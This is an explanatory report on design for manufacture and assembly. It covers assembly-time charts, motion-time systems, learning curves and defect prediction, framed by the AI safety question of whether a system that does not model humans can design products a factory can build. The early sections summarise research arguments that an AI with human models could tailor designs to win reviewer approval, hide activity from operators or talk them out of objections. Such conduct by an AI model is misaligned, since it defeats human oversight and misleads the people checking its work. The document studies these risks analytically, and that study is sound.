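# Design for manufacture and assembly: how much a design system must know about factory workers and suppliers

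## What manufacturability demands, and why some want a designer that does not model people

Design for manufacture and assembly (DFMA) is the practice of designing a product so that a factory can make its parts and put them together cheaply and without faults. Design for manufacture covers how the parts are made, including whether a moulding machine can fill a housing or a cutter can reach the bottom of a slot. Design for assembly covers how a worker or a machine picks up the parts and joins them. Engineers developed both for commercial reasons, but they also bear on a proposal from AI safety. Some researchers would like powerful systems to do science and engineering without learning about people, which raises the question of whether a system that knows physics and geometry, but nothing about people, can design a product that a factory can build.

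The Indian course programme NPTEL traces the idea behind DFMA to 1788, when a Frenchman named LeBlanc devised interchangeable parts for muskets, which craftsmen had until then made one at a time. A gunsmith who fits each lock to its own stock can correct for a bad drawing as he works. Interchangeable parts aren't fitted individually, so more of the design has to be right on paper. Even so, firms long kept design and manufacturing separate. According to HKUST's lecture notes *Design For Manufacturing/Assembly (DFM, DFA, DFMA)*, designers would draw the product and sometimes build a working prototype. A manufacturing team planned the tooling only after approval, and it often substituted a different thickness of sheet metal or size of screw.

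Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst did much of the early work on closing that gap, from the 1970s on. In *DFA*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture, Whitney (2004) describes how the work began with the physics of feeding parts to a machine, moved on to experiments on handling and inserting them, and then led to a scoring method and software. Whitney also reports an informal Ford estimate that the equipment used to make a product contains about 1,000 parts for every part in the product. General Motors put the figure at 1,800. A late change to one part can therefore require changes to a lot of tooling.

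Much DFMA advice seems purely geometric, such as adding a chamfer (a bevelled edge) to guide a pin into its hole, inserting each part from above, and choosing shapes that do not tangle in the bin. A designer with a good physics simulator could probably work out most of that alone. But Whitney also advises making a part symmetric if its orientation does not matter, and *obviously* asymmetric if it does. Whether the asymmetry is obvious depends on who is assembling the part. A simulator can detect a half-millimetre difference between two ends as easily as a ten-millimetre one, but a person at the end of a shift may not. Whitney borrows a joke from the engineer Peter Will, whose ideal product is one that a blind person in a boxing glove could put together with one hand. Most of what this requires is clearance and stability, but the joke defines those requirements by what a person can do.

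### Three meanings of "buildable"

Part of the difficulty is that "a factory can build it" covers several different claims.

A design is *physically possible* if the material bears the load, no two parts occupy the same space, and each part has a path to its place. It is *makeable once* if a skilled person can build it. A toolmaker with time and good machines can file a part to fit, pack a gap with a sliver of metal and throw away the first two attempts. Whitney quotes a saying about the difference between this and manufacturing: "Just because you can make something doesn't mean you can manufacture it." A design is *makeable in quantity* if a stated factory can make a stated number at a stated cost, with the workers and suppliers it actually has.

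The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* sets out ten levels for rating how ready a technology is for production. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the US government, summarises the scale as a question: "Produceable at relevant cost, scale, and schedule?" At level 4, a contractor can produce the technology in a laboratory. Levels 5 and 6 require prototypes made in conditions somewhat like a shop floor's, level 8 requires a working pilot line, and level 10 requires full-rate production that meets its unit-cost goals. DSIAC's *New Release* (2025), a notice from a defence information centre, announces a new edition of the handbook for assessors, so the scale is still in use.

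The higher levels differ from the lower ones largely in who does the work. From level 7, where the setting has to be "production representative", the definitions do not allow reliance on laboratory staff. For the pilot line, they list workers' skill levels, work instructions and lighting among the elements of realism. They define manufacturability partly as the ability to "consistently produce at the required level of cost and quality", and no one can judge consistency or cost from the object alone.

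One missile-defence programme shows how far apart "makeable once" and "makeable in quantity" can be. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress, and GAO's *DOD Can Achieve Better Outcomes* (2010) looks at four weapon programmes with known cost and schedule trouble. One of them was the Exoatmospheric Kill Vehicle, a device for hitting ballistic missile warheads in mid-flight. The contractor was under orders to deliver at the earliest possible date, and engineers built the early lots by hand because no automated production process existed. The vehicles came out dissimilar, which GAO expected to make refurbishing them difficult. So highly skilled people could certainly make the thing. What they could not do was make the same thing each time. (The case illustrates the gap and does not measure it. GAO picked the programme because it was in trouble,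 and the contractor was also changing the design while suppliers were already producing parts.)

The best design also depends on production volume. Whitney reproduces a 1993 scheme by Karl Ulrich and colleagues that sorts products by lifetime volume and by how much a delay in development would hurt. For circuit breakers, which have high volume and little urgency, the scheme gives the traditional advice to combine parts and consider automatic assembly. For machine tools, which have low volume, it recommends avoiding expensive tooling and using standard components. A single complicated moulding that replaces several simple parts could suit the circuit breaker but not the machine tool, so the designer needs to know about the order book and the factory as well as the part.

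GAO lists nine areas of risk that a readiness assessment covers. One is manufacturing personnel, which includes what skills the work needs, whether workers who have them are available, and how many. Another is materials, which includes assessing potential suppliers as early as level 3. Assessing whether a product can be made in quantity therefore requires information about people, but the list doesn't specify how much of this the designer has to know, as opposed to a production engineer or a buyer who reads the design later.

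### STEM AI

This is more than a question of office organisation because of a proposal that Evan Hubinger named STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared ways to build very capable systems without losing control of them. Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety.

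In this approach, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which inspect the model's internal computation, to make sure it stays within that sandbox. The sandbox is a limit on subject matter, not a locked-down computer, though developers could sensibly add one.

Some hope that a model with no detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking the people in charge of it. Hubinger also hopes, more speculatively, that not modelling humans could make it easier to prevent a system from becoming an agent with its own aims, because a system that models agents, including humans, may be more likely to become one.

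Even with this restriction, Hubinger thinks the best STEM AIs would probably be malign in the limit, because pursuing almost any goal hard enough gives a system intermediate aims that conflict with people's. Safety has to come from training that stops such aims from arising in practice. The sandbox is not quite enough for this, because a model that considers only STEM problems could still create other models, which might consider anything. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any learned optimisation or make sure that any optimisation is myopic, which roughly means that the model picks its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's later consequences. He is unsure that either is the right answer.

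Hubinger also doubts the usefulness of STEM AI, since confinement to STEM problems could "massively limit the applicability" of an advanced system. But he points to protein folding and nanotechnology as purely STEM problems whose solution could bring enormous economic gains and cure major illnesses. STEM AI might be a good substitute for someone who wants advanced AI for those purposes, but not for someone who wants the first advanced AI to help make the second one safe. Its safety guarantee depends on its not thinking about humans, which rules out thinking about how to align an AI with them. Hubinger worries that the technology such a system produced could make powerful AI easier to build without making it more likely to be safe.

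Neither of Hubinger's examples involves an assembly line, and the way a protein folds does not depend on factory workers. He includes engineering in the training material, but does not draw a line between abstract engineering and the kind that requires someone to reach behind a bracket with a screwdriver. Much of the economic value of engineering comes from the second kind, so the usefulness of STEM AI depends quite heavily on where that line can be drawn.

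### The case against human models

Hubinger refers readers to an essay from the year before, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), for the reasons to avoid modelling people. In it, Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and MIRI, asked researchers to put more effort into safe systems that do not model people. Their main argument uses an example close to engineering design.

Suppose developers have built a very capable AI and want it to design a new city's mass transit system, but they aren't sure it is safe. They run it in isolation on data for an invented city, then on data for a more unusual one. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Should the developers use the AI for the real city?

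Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether a design's looking good is evidence that it is good depends on whether the system contains a model of people. If it does not, a good-looking design is decent evidence of a good one, because the system had no way to aim at looking good. If it does, the design is probably suited in many ways both to moving passengers and to winning approval. Where those two aims conflict, the reviewers have to worry that the design favours approval, since the only test it has passed is their own judgement. They have lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. The paper compares this with studying from past exam papers, which raises the score but makes it a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

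Much the same worry applies to a gearbox. A system that has learned what design reviewers like can produce a clean exploded view and a convincing cost table whether or not the gears can be installed.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If developers reject each odd-looking design and then adjust the system, the repeated adjustments gradually favour designs that get past the developers. They argue that this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than constantly inside the system.

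Manipulation is a larger concern of the same kind. A system with a good psychological model of an operator can much more easily hide an activity from them or talk them out of an objection. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system with accurate models of people differs only slightly from one that uses those models against them.

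That closeness matters because of bugs. Developers may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, so they would like every system *near* the intended one to be safe as well. Imagine a mistake that leaves the system pursuing some objective without limit, or with a plus sign where a minus should be. Kumar and Garrabrant would much rather that the objective concerned puzzles than human preferences. The very worst outcomes, in their view, need information about what people care about. They add that outsiders could exploit such information too, by threatening a system that holds accurate human values and wants to satisfy them. (The essay has two further concerns, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer and that it might turn into an agent inside the larger system. On the agent, they think the added risk is small.)

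Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard these arguments as decisive, and they list several difficulties. Under the heading "Implicit Human Models", they note that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal something about the human purposes behind them. This matters again once people start to write the designer's tasks and mark its answers. Their example is a transit system. People will ride in it, so it is hard to see how anyone could specify the task without modelling people to some degree. They offer theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as complex tasks that are independent of humans. Manufacturing atom by atom would presumably not require a worker to tell left-hand brackets from right-hand ones. Ordinary manufacturing, such as in a toaster factory, looks more like the transit system because people assemble the product.

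### Four levels of human content

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether human modelling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all.

An all-or-nothing ban on human models fits DFMA badly. If a human model is any part of a system that predicts what people do, can do, want or approve of, then the number of seconds a worker needs to pick up a screw is a human model, and so is a simulation of the purchasing manager. Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about things like the simulation. Their stock example is a machine-learning model that predicts, with high accuracy, whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. A ban that treated the screw-handling time the same way would be either trivial to break or impossible to follow.

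A graded scale is more useful. The one below is new to this report, not a standard from engineering or AI safety. It grades *human content*, the facts about people that an engineering requirement depends on, whether or not anyone has stated them.

1. *A fixed number.* Whitney's spreadsheet for assembly costs has one cell for labour, with $0.04 per second in it. The designer multiplies by that figure and needs to know nothing about how the firm and its workers arrived at it.
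2. *A table that varies with the design.* The same spreadsheet holds handling times, which depend on a code for the part: 1.13 seconds for one code, 1.8 for another. A change to the part changes the time. The imagined worker stays the same throughout.
3. *A response model*, which predicts how people's performance changes in new conditions. A factory that is about to double its output may want to know how much faster a crew will be at its five-hundredth unit than at its fiftieth. The usual tool is a learning curve, and the Department of Defense expects contractors to have analysed theirs against actual data by readiness level 9.
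4. *A strategic model*, which predicts how people or firms pursue their own interests. In another of the troubled programmes that GAO examined, an air-launched missile, the main contractor relied on lower-tier suppliers to report their own capabilities, did not oversee their work effectively, and got defective parts. To guess which of those reports to believe, a system would have to consider what a supplier gains by saying yes.

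The level describes the form in which the designer holds a fact, not the process that produced it. A firm and a union may bargain for months over wages, but the designer sees only the result, $0.04 entered in a cell. The scale is of practical interest because a fact that starts out strategic can sometimes reach the designer as a number, provided that somebody else has done the strategic thinking and the number stays true for long enough.

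The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. A learning curve for a line that has run for two years is hardly more than a smoothed table. It fully becomes a response model when someone applies it to a new product and a new crew.

The level matters because Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons apply much more strongly at the top of the scale than at the bottom. A system that knows a worker takes 1.13 seconds to pick up a certain part could choose that part over a slower one. It is hard to see how it could use the figure to get a false claim past a design reviewer, because the figure has almost nothing to do with what reviewers notice or believe. A useful model of how a supplier bargains, by contrast, has to cover what the supplier wants, what it suspects, what it would rather not disclose and which offers it will accept. Very little of this is specific to suppliers, so the model could also help the system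 mislead a reviewer, who has wants and suspicions too.

Bugs should also be easier to catch in software that does not model people. If someone enters the labour rate with the wrong sign, the software will favour designs that waste labour, but the first person to read the cost sheet should notice that something is wrong. If a system that can predict and steer a negotiation has an error in its aims, it might do damage by influencing the people who would otherwise catch the error.

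The scale ranks knowledge by how much it helps a system predict and influence people, which is what the safety argument is about. Knowledge at the lower levels can still cause harm. A wrong number can make a product fail, and a capable system might infer a good deal about human hands and eyes from enough tables, though presumably much less about persuasion.

The boundary between a table of stored times and a response model will probably cause factories the most trouble. A stored time can stand in for a worker as long as the new part and the new workers resemble those in the original timing. Otherwise, the design system or a production engineer reviewing the drawing has to predict how people will cope with a job that nobody has measured.

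## Estimating how long a person takes to assemble the product

A manufacturability review can begin by estimating how many seconds a person needs to put the product together. With Boothroyd and Dewhurst's method, an engineer can do this on paper. The engineer describes each part with a code, looks up the stored time for that code, adds up the times and converts the total into a score. The method's charts supplied the 1.13 and 1.8 seconds in Whitney's spreadsheet.

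Whitney gives the order of work. The engineer lists the parts in a structured way, works out how each one meets its neighbours, and chooses a reasonable sequence for assembling them. Each part then gets two times from the charts. The handling time covers picking the part up and turning it the right way round, and the insertion time covers putting it in place and, if necessary, fixing it there. Next the engineer marks the parts that are theoretically necessary, which never include fasteners. The last step is a division:

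$$\text{assembly efficiency} = \frac{3 \times \text{number of theoretically necessary parts}}{\text{total estimated assembly time in seconds}}$$

An easy part takes roughly three seconds to assemble. The shortest times in the charts are 1.13 seconds for handling and 1.5 seconds for insertion, or 2.63 seconds together, so a score near 100% would mean a product with no unnecessary parts and no awkward ones. Real products score much lower, with Whitney putting kludges at 5% and good designs at 30%.

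The handling code depends partly on the part's symmetry, which the method measures with two angles. *Aggregate assembly process planning for concurrent engineering* (Laguda, 2002) defines the first as how far a part must turn end over end before its orientation repeats, and the second as how far it must turn about its axis of insertion. A plain round pin has angles of 180 and 0 degrees. A screw must go in with the correct end first, so its angles are 360 and 0. A part that fits in only one way has angles of 360 and 360. Handling time increases with the sum of the two angles.

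Software can work out those angles from a CAD (computer-aided design) model, along with size and thickness. Other inputs are harder to compute. *Reasoning* (Namouz, Summers and Mocko, 2012) reproduces extracts from the charts that show how much these inputs affect the estimated time. For a part that needs only one hand, the engineer decides whether it is "easy to grasp and manipulate" or presents "handling difficulties", and the second answer adds 0.71 to 0.80 seconds. For insertion, the engineer judges whether the part lines up easily, whether it resists going in, and whether someone will have to hold it down during later steps. A part with none of these problems takes 1.5 seconds to insert, but the same part takes 5.5 seconds if it needs holding down.

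Namouz and colleagues, who worked at Clemson University, had engineering students apply the method to a Pilot G-2 pen, the kind with a click button. One pair of students produced this estimate:

| Part | Handling (s) | Insertion (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.95 | 1.50 | 3.45 |
| Bottom | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Button | 1.80 | 1.50 | 3.30 |
| Cartridge | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Spring | 5.60 | 1.50 | 7.10 |
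| Base | 1.50 | 6.00 | 7.50 |
| Grip | 1.50 | 5.00 | 6.50 |
| Whole pen | 15.35 | 18.50 | 33.85 |

The spring, base and grip account for 62% of the estimated assembly time. The spring has a long handling time because the students gave it a code for parts that tangle or flex, while the base and grip have long insertion times. A designer who wanted to make the pen quicker to assemble would start with these three parts, and identifying them is arguably more useful than knowing the total time.

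### Counting the necessary parts

To calculate an efficiency from the 33.85 seconds, someone has to decide how many of the seven parts the pen needs. Whitney tests neighbouring parts by asking whether they have to be of different materials, whether they move relative to each other after assembly, and whether anyone will need to take them apart later for use, repair, inspection or an upgrade. If all the answers are no, the designer should consider making the two parts as one.

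The pen has three necessary parts: the cartridge, which slides and eventually runs dry, the spring, which has to flex, and something to hold them both. Its efficiency is therefore 9 divided by 33.85, or 27%. But the button also slides relative to the barrel, so another engineer might count four parts and get 35%. A colleague could object that the button might be moulded onto the end of the cartridge, if it is acceptable to throw away the button with every refill. This difference in counting moves the score by eight points, across Whitney's mark for a good design, without any change to the pen.

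Part of this disagreement is about what buyers do and prefer. The barrel has to open if they refill their pens rather than throw them away, and a soft grip counts as a necessary second material if they would dislike a hard one enough. A design system can take such facts as requirements ("refillable: yes"), but it can't derive them from the geometry.

The efficiency score can also greatly understate a saving. *Hand-Calculated Savings* (Range, 2013) describes how a design consultancy reduced a laser-focusing assembly from 374 parts to 148. The estimated assembly time fell by more than half, from 0.92 hours to 0.43, yet the efficiency rose only from 16.6% to 20.7%. Those figures imply that the number of "necessary" parts dropped from about 184 to about 107, which lowered the score while the shorter time raised it. The number should have barely changed if it included only the parts that the product's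 function requires. Range's firm counted necessary parts by leaving out the fasteners, which is quicker than asking Whitney's questions about every pair but presumably counts many avoidable parts as necessary.

The estimated time is more reliable than the efficiency. The efficiency is useful for comparing two versions of a product when the same person has counted the parts in both by the same rule.

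### Where the seconds come from

Boothroyd's handling and insertion experiments date from the 1970s, and Whitney notes that the data for manual assembly originally came from graduate students. Namouz and colleagues describe the times as empirical data from manufacturing. Both descriptions may be right for different parts of the charts, but a designer who looks up 1.13 seconds cannot tell whose work was timed. A graduate student in a laboratory is probably young, with good eyesight, and has probably not been doing the same job for hours.

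Range's second case gives some idea of how accurate the charts are in a real workplace. The product was a piece of industrial test equipment with more than 1,700 parts, which took about six and a half hours to assemble. Because it was already in pre-production, the consultancy could compare its estimates with measured times. The estimate for the whole product was off by 2%, and the worst of three subassembly estimates was off by 5%. For single operations, errors of 20% were common and some reached about 200%. Range attributes these errors mainly to simplifications, such as ignoring the charts' corrections for heavy parts and unusual fasteners. The errors tended to cancel out over a whole subassembly.

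This result is encouraging, but it comes from a firm that sells this kind of analysis. The consultancy also supplemented the charts with factors for rearranging the workspace and for repeated passes, such as going round a ring of screws a second time to tighten them. Its engineers set these factors from their own understanding of the job. Even taken at face value, the result is more useful for quoting a price for the finished product, where errors in individual operations can cancel, than for deciding whether to replace one screw with one clip, which depends on a single operation.

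The main alternative is a predetermined motion time system, which breaks a job into individual movements (reaching, grasping, moving and positioning) and gives each a stored time. The result is a *standard time*, the time a trained worker should need for a defined operation. Butcher (1953), in *Predetermined motion times*, traces the idea to Frederick Taylor, who wanted a central file of times for every industrial operation so that engineers would not keep timing the same job in different plants. Such a file would have been enormous, but breaking operations into basic movements made it manageable, provided that a movement takes about as long in one job as in another. A.B. Segur, who developed an early system, stated this principle in 1927: "the time required for all experts to perform true fundamental motions is a constant."

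Segur's principle applies to experts, not new recruits. Producing the constants also took judgment as well as observation. Butcher explains that time-study engineers compared each worker with a mental picture of normal speed and adjusted the measured time to match, scaling it down if the worker looked slow. Every standard time obtained this way therefore depends partly on an engineer's opinion of how fast people should work.

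Butcher compared two systems that industry had widely adopted. Methods-Time Measurement, or MTM, came out of drill-press work at Westinghouse, and Work-Factor came from a group at the radio maker Philco who wanted to eliminate judgements of pace. The two agreed very closely on basic arm movements longer than four inches, excluding the effects of weight and of help from the rest of the body. But a Work-Factor standard was based on a level of activity about 25% higher than the MTM one. The agreement suggests that the times reflect how arms actually move. The 25% difference looks more like a convention about effort, and a designer who took times from both systems without noticing it would be mixing times based on different levels of effort.

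Some of this detail is close to physics. From films of industrial work, Butcher fitted the time for short hand movements to

$$T = aD^{b}$$

where *D* is the distance in inches and *T* is in MTM's unit, a hundred-thousandth of an hour (0.036 seconds). For movements that need no fine control, *a* is about 2.6 and *b* lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so a three-inch movement takes around a fifth of a second. A system could store that equation as easily as it stores the stiffness of steel.

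A design system would lack the list of movements that MTM requires. The Boothroyd-Dewhurst charts start from a description of the part, whereas MTM starts from a description of what the worker does, so an MTM analyst can account for a bin that is too far away, which the charts ignore. Describing the movements takes more work. INFORMS's *Integrating MODAPTS and Artificial Intelligence for Data-Driven Work Measurement and Methods Improvement* (2025) describes conventional practice as manual and dependent on scarce specialists, and proposes that computer vision and language software do some of the work. *Ease of product assembly through a time-based design methodology* (Desai, 2019) uses scores to convert features such as shape, weight and type of fastener into MTM units. Designers can use these scores before anyone has laid out a workstation, but the method is closer to the Boothroyd-Dewhurst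 charts because it starts from the part.

### Taking the judgement out

If the subjective answers in the Boothroyd-Dewhurst method cause difficulty, one remedy is to leave them out. Namouz and colleagues tried this with the pen. Their students had two 75-minute lectures on the method and then worked in pairs for one class period, each student with a pen to take apart. Twenty pairs handed in estimates. The researchers dropped three because the students had confused handling codes with insertion codes, which left 17.

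Those 17 estimates ranged from 23.64 to 44.89 seconds, with a mean of 35.12 and a standard deviation of 5.88. The highest was nearly twice the lowest, even though everyone had received the same training and had the same model of pen. The pairs may not have been fully independent, since two of them submitted identical handling and insertion totals, as did another two. Most of the disagreement was about insertion, where totals ranged from 12.5 to 31.5 seconds, compared with 7.45 to 17.1 seconds for handling.

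The researchers then recalculated each estimate as if the students had not answered the last subjective question in each chart, using the average of the times for the two possible answers instead. The handling question was whether the part is easy to grasp, and the insertion question was whether it resists insertion. The mean estimate rose 15%, from 35.12 to 40.40 seconds. Namouz and colleagues consider this tolerable because Boothroyd and Dewhurst allow for variation of up to 50%. They see an opportunity for software that needs fewer human answers.

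All 17 individual estimates rose, one pair's by 3% and another's by 50%. The students had mostly picked the quicker answer, so averaging it with the slower one added time. The estimates did not get closer together. The standard deviation rose to 6.65 but remained about 17% of the mean. If disagreements about grasp and resistance had been the main cause of the spread, removing them should have narrowed it. The judgements that the researchers left in place are a likelier cause, especially whether someone has to hold a part down, which adds four seconds each time.

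Dropping the answers therefore made the estimated times longer but no more consistent. It also obscured the information a designer most wants, because the average gives a part that slips out of the fingers the same handling time as one of the same size and shape that doesn't. The study can't show which pair of students was right, because it compares estimates with one another and not with measured times, and Namouz and colleagues say the sample is too small to generalise from. But students judged how easy a part was to grasp just after grasping it, and using the average discards that observation.

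### Predicting the time from geometry

Other researchers have tried to eliminate the questions. Owensby and Summers (2014), in *Assembly Time Estimation*, report that the Boothroyd-Dewhurst software requires 49 answers for each part, 16 of them subjective. Their own tool requires none because it reads the *mates* in a CAD model, which are the constraints a designer adds to specify that one face lies against another or that a shaft shares an axis with a hole. It uses these to build a network of connected parts, calculates 29 measures of the network's complexity, and passes them to neural networks that estimate the assembly time.

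Real assembly times weren't available to train the neural networks, so Owensby and Summers used Boothroyd-Dewhurst estimates. The tool therefore predicts what an analyst would estimate, and the analyst's subjective answers still affect its results through the training data.

Owensby and Summers tested the tool on an electric knife, for which a Boothroyd-Dewhurst analysis gave an assembly time of 212 seconds. Three versions trained on twelve different products were off by 4% to 19%. Three others, whose training sets used the same products more than once, were off by 48% to 214%. Owensby and Summers report the largest error as 68% because they divide by the predicted time instead of the Boothroyd-Dewhurst time. Variety in the training products seems to matter a lot, but a test on one product is weak evidence.

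They also asked students to add the mates to an identical set of parts for a solar garden light. Ten finished models produced predicted assembly times from 89 to 146 seconds, against a target of 129. Only the students' CAD habits varied, so the estimate depended on who added the mates, even though no one had answered a subjective question.

In a related experiment using a car maker's data, Miller, Summers and colleagues (2014), in *Manufacturing Assembly Time Estimation Using Structural Complexity Metric Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, trained neural networks on the assembly of one vehicle's instrument panel to predict MTM-based time estimates. In the best test, every prediction for that panel was within 2.5% of the target. When they applied the same networks to an insulating panel from elsewhere in the vehicle, errors ranged from −42% to +435%.

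The 2.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the 24 examples were successive stages of a single assembly, each with the total time up to that point, and the test examples fell between stages the networks had already seen. Towards the end, the total times for neighbouring stages differ by only about 3%, so copying the previous total would have been nearly as accurate. The networks failed on the insulating panel, which is a fairer test of whether they had learned anything general about assembly.

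Miller and colleagues also used more than geometry, building the connection networks from CAD models, observations of the line and informal interviews with the people who worked on it. The networks leave out some of the work they saw. When a worker takes two transport covers off a heater and puts them in the recycling bin, no parts become connected, so the method assigns no time to that work. Miller and colleagues regard such tasks as adding no real value to the product, but workers still have to do them and the firm still pays for the time.

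Less detailed drawings give less accurate estimates. *Complexity Connectivity Metrics* (Namouz and Summers, 2013) reports predictions within 40% of the target "as built" time from low-detail CAD models. That may be accurate enough to choose between two early concepts if one is clearly simpler.

Better software won't fix all of this, because some of the variation in assembly time comes from things the drawing doesn't record. *CAD-feature enhanced machine learning for manufacturing effort estimation on sheet metal bending* (2026) points out that measured bending times include differences between operators and between machine set-ups. The CAD model doesn't record these differences, so training on more CAD models can't recover them. Hand assembly presumably has at least as much variation of this kind.

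von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge (2026), in *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans*, take a more physical approach. Their software receives only the shapes of the parts and works out an assembly order by taking the product apart in a physics simulator. It prefers orders that follow design-for-assembly advice, such as working from above, seldom turning the product over, and not making anyone hold loose parts. On 136 assemblies, this reduced the estimated assembly time by 35% compared with a simpler planner.

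However, the estimate is for a robot arm on a moving base. Von Arx and colleagues calculated how long the arm would need to carry out each plan because, they say, no public dataset pairs assembly sequences with measured human times. They acknowledge that this measure leaves out tight fits, heavy parts and parts that are hard to handle. It also adds no time for parts that need holding in place, which the software counts separately. In the Boothroyd-Dewhurst insertion chart, holding is one of the conditions that add the most time. The 35% is good evidence that the planner finds shorter routes, but it doesn't establish that a person would finish 35% sooner.

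Design rules like "work from above" are probably the best way to use human data without a person in the loop. Once someone has written this rule down, software needs only gravity and a direction to apply it. But it became a rule because people found working from above quicker and could see what they were doing, and software that has the rule but not the timings can't check whether it still applies.

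### Practice

All of these times describe somebody who already knows the job, and people get faster with repetition. The usual formula for a learning curve is

$$T_n = T_1\, n^{\log_2 r}$$

where *T*₁ is the time for the first unit, *Tₙ* is the time for the *n*th, and *r* is the learning rate. On an 80% curve, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling of the number built reduces the time per unit to 80% of what it was. If the first unit takes 100 minutes, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The exponent is about −0.322, so the hundredth unit takes 100 to the power −0.322 of the first unit's time, or about 23%.

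Suppose the pen follows an 80% learning curve and the chart's estimate of 33.85 seconds is right for the hundredth pen. The first pen would then take about 149 seconds, and the first hundred would average about 49 seconds each. A factory that makes millions of pens can ignore the difference, but a workshop that makes only a hundred units of a product would underestimate its labour by nearly a third if it used the chart's estimate.

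A design system can calculate how assembly time falls with practice from a table in which the designer stores a first-unit time and a learning rate. The rate is hard to know in advance, and a modest error in it can more than double the estimate. The hundredth unit takes about 23% of the first unit's time on an 80% learning curve and about 50% on a 90% curve. The rate also reflects improvements other than workers getting faster, such as supervisors moving the bins and engineers fixing a part that always jams. Some of the improvement is lost if half the crew leaves.

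The formula also has no lower limit. By the millionth pen, the 80% curve predicts 1.7 seconds to assemble all seven parts, which is less than the time the charts list for a single easy part. Someone has to decide where the curve flattens out, and the stored times for practised workers are a sensible limit.

Range's laser-focusing assembly shows how wrong an estimate based on an assumed learning rate can be. The estimate for the redesign was 26 minutes, and the first prototype took 30, a gap that Range attributes partly to learning. If 26 minutes had been the time for the hundredth unit on an 80% learning curve, the first unit should have taken almost two hours. Perhaps the builders had practiced on the old design, or perhaps the assembly was so simple that there was little to learn. The usable rate depended on the crew's history and on how unfamiliar the job was, so a stored rate is risky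 for a new product and a new crew.

### A better score and a worse staple gun

Even an accurate assembly time can lead a designer in the wrong direction. Whitney gives the example of a heavy-duty staple gun with an assembly efficiency of 17%. A set of improvements raised this to 25%, and further changes would have raised it to 30% but might have made the gun work less well. A low-cost staple gun that already contains many of the suggested improvements scores 31%, but Whitney asks whether it is a better staple gun.

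The formula can't answer that, because it includes a part count and a time but not how hard the gun hits or how long it lasts. A design system that pursued only efficiency would tend to choose the cheap gun, even if it had no wish to please a reviewer and no model of one. Whitney quotes an engineer whose team was told not to use screws and switched to snap fits. The team then had to make the product survive a drop test, and it fell apart when they dropped it. A physics simulation could have predicted that failure if someone had told the designers that customers drop things.

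A design system can look up the assembly time for each part in a chart, but it can safely optimise against that chart only if someone has also written down what users need from the product, specifically enough to test whether a design meets those needs. For a staple gun, the requirement could be "drives a 14 mm staple flush into oak, ten thousand times". If it were only "a good staple gun", the system would have to go back to modelling the customer to work out what "good" means.

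In ordinary cases, the second level of human content, a table of times that vary with the design, is enough to estimate assembly time. It works best for estimating the total time practised people take to assemble a product from familiar kinds of parts in a long production run. Even then, someone has to judge grasp, alignment and resistance. Owensby and Summers found these hard to judge from a CAD model without picking the part up and trying to insert it, and a system that has only the model faces the same difficulty.

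The table can give the wrong time when working conditions change but the part doesn't. Thick gloves or a cold building can add seconds to a job without changing any code in the table. Until the factory times the job again, only a response model can estimate the new time. An estimate in seconds also leaves out whether the worker will fit the part backwards or strain a wrist, and both can happen even when assembly is quick.

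## Checking that workers can assemble it without mistakes or injury

An estimate of assembly time leaves out mistakes and injuries, so a manufacturability review has to check for them separately. A worker can swing a heavy part onto a conveyor in a few seconds, but the harm may appear only after months of repeating the motion. Mistakes show sooner, and one way to predict them uses the time estimates.

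### Shapes that prevent mistakes

Engineers call designing out errors mistake-proofing, or *poka-yoke* in Japanese. The surest method is to remove the worker's choice, for example by using a plain pin that works either way up, which can't be inserted upside down however tired the worker is. If a part has to be asymmetric, the designer can add a key, such as an off-centre peg, that lets it seat only in the correct orientation. The worker then doesn't have to identify that orientation in advance, but still has to notice when the part hasn't seated and turn it rather than force it.

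Whitney recommends making parts obviously asymmetric when their orientation matters. This depends more on the worker, who has to look at the part and have enough light to see the difference. A lead-in, such as a chamfer (a bevelled edge), depends on how accurately the worker places the part. A chamfer that extends 2 mm beyond the edge of a hole will catch a pin that arrives up to 2 mm off centre. A designer who knew how accurately people place parts could choose the chamfer's width to match.

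Software could test a key by trying the part in every orientation, using no information about people except how hard they push. But a key does not stop a worker from leaving a part out. Sometimes the designer can prevent this by making the next part fit only when the earlier one is in place. This rarely works for a washer under a bolt head, because the bolt goes in just as well without it.

Much of this knowledge comes from studying past faults. Withka's *Case Study of Assembly Defects in Manufactured Products* traced defects in six ordinary products, including a hair dryer and a car door handle, to features of their design, and it suggested changes. Predicting defects in a product that nobody has built yet is harder.

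### Predicting defects from assembly time

Hinckley and Barkan, in *Improving Product Quality and Productivity Using Better Guidelines for Concept Design*, proposed a way to do it with the estimated times from design-for-assembly charts. From the time for each operation they subtract the time that the simplest possible operation would take, usually about two seconds. The remainder measures how difficult the operation is, and the sum over the whole product is its complexity:

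$$C_f = T - t_0 N$$

Here *T* is the total estimated assembly time, *N* is the number of operations and *t*₀ is the two-second minimum. If each of the Pilot pen's seven parts counts as one operation, its complexity is 33.85 − 14, or 19.85 seconds. The spring, base and grip make up 62% of the assembly time but 76% of the complexity. If the measure is right, most faulty pens should have something wrong with one of those three parts.

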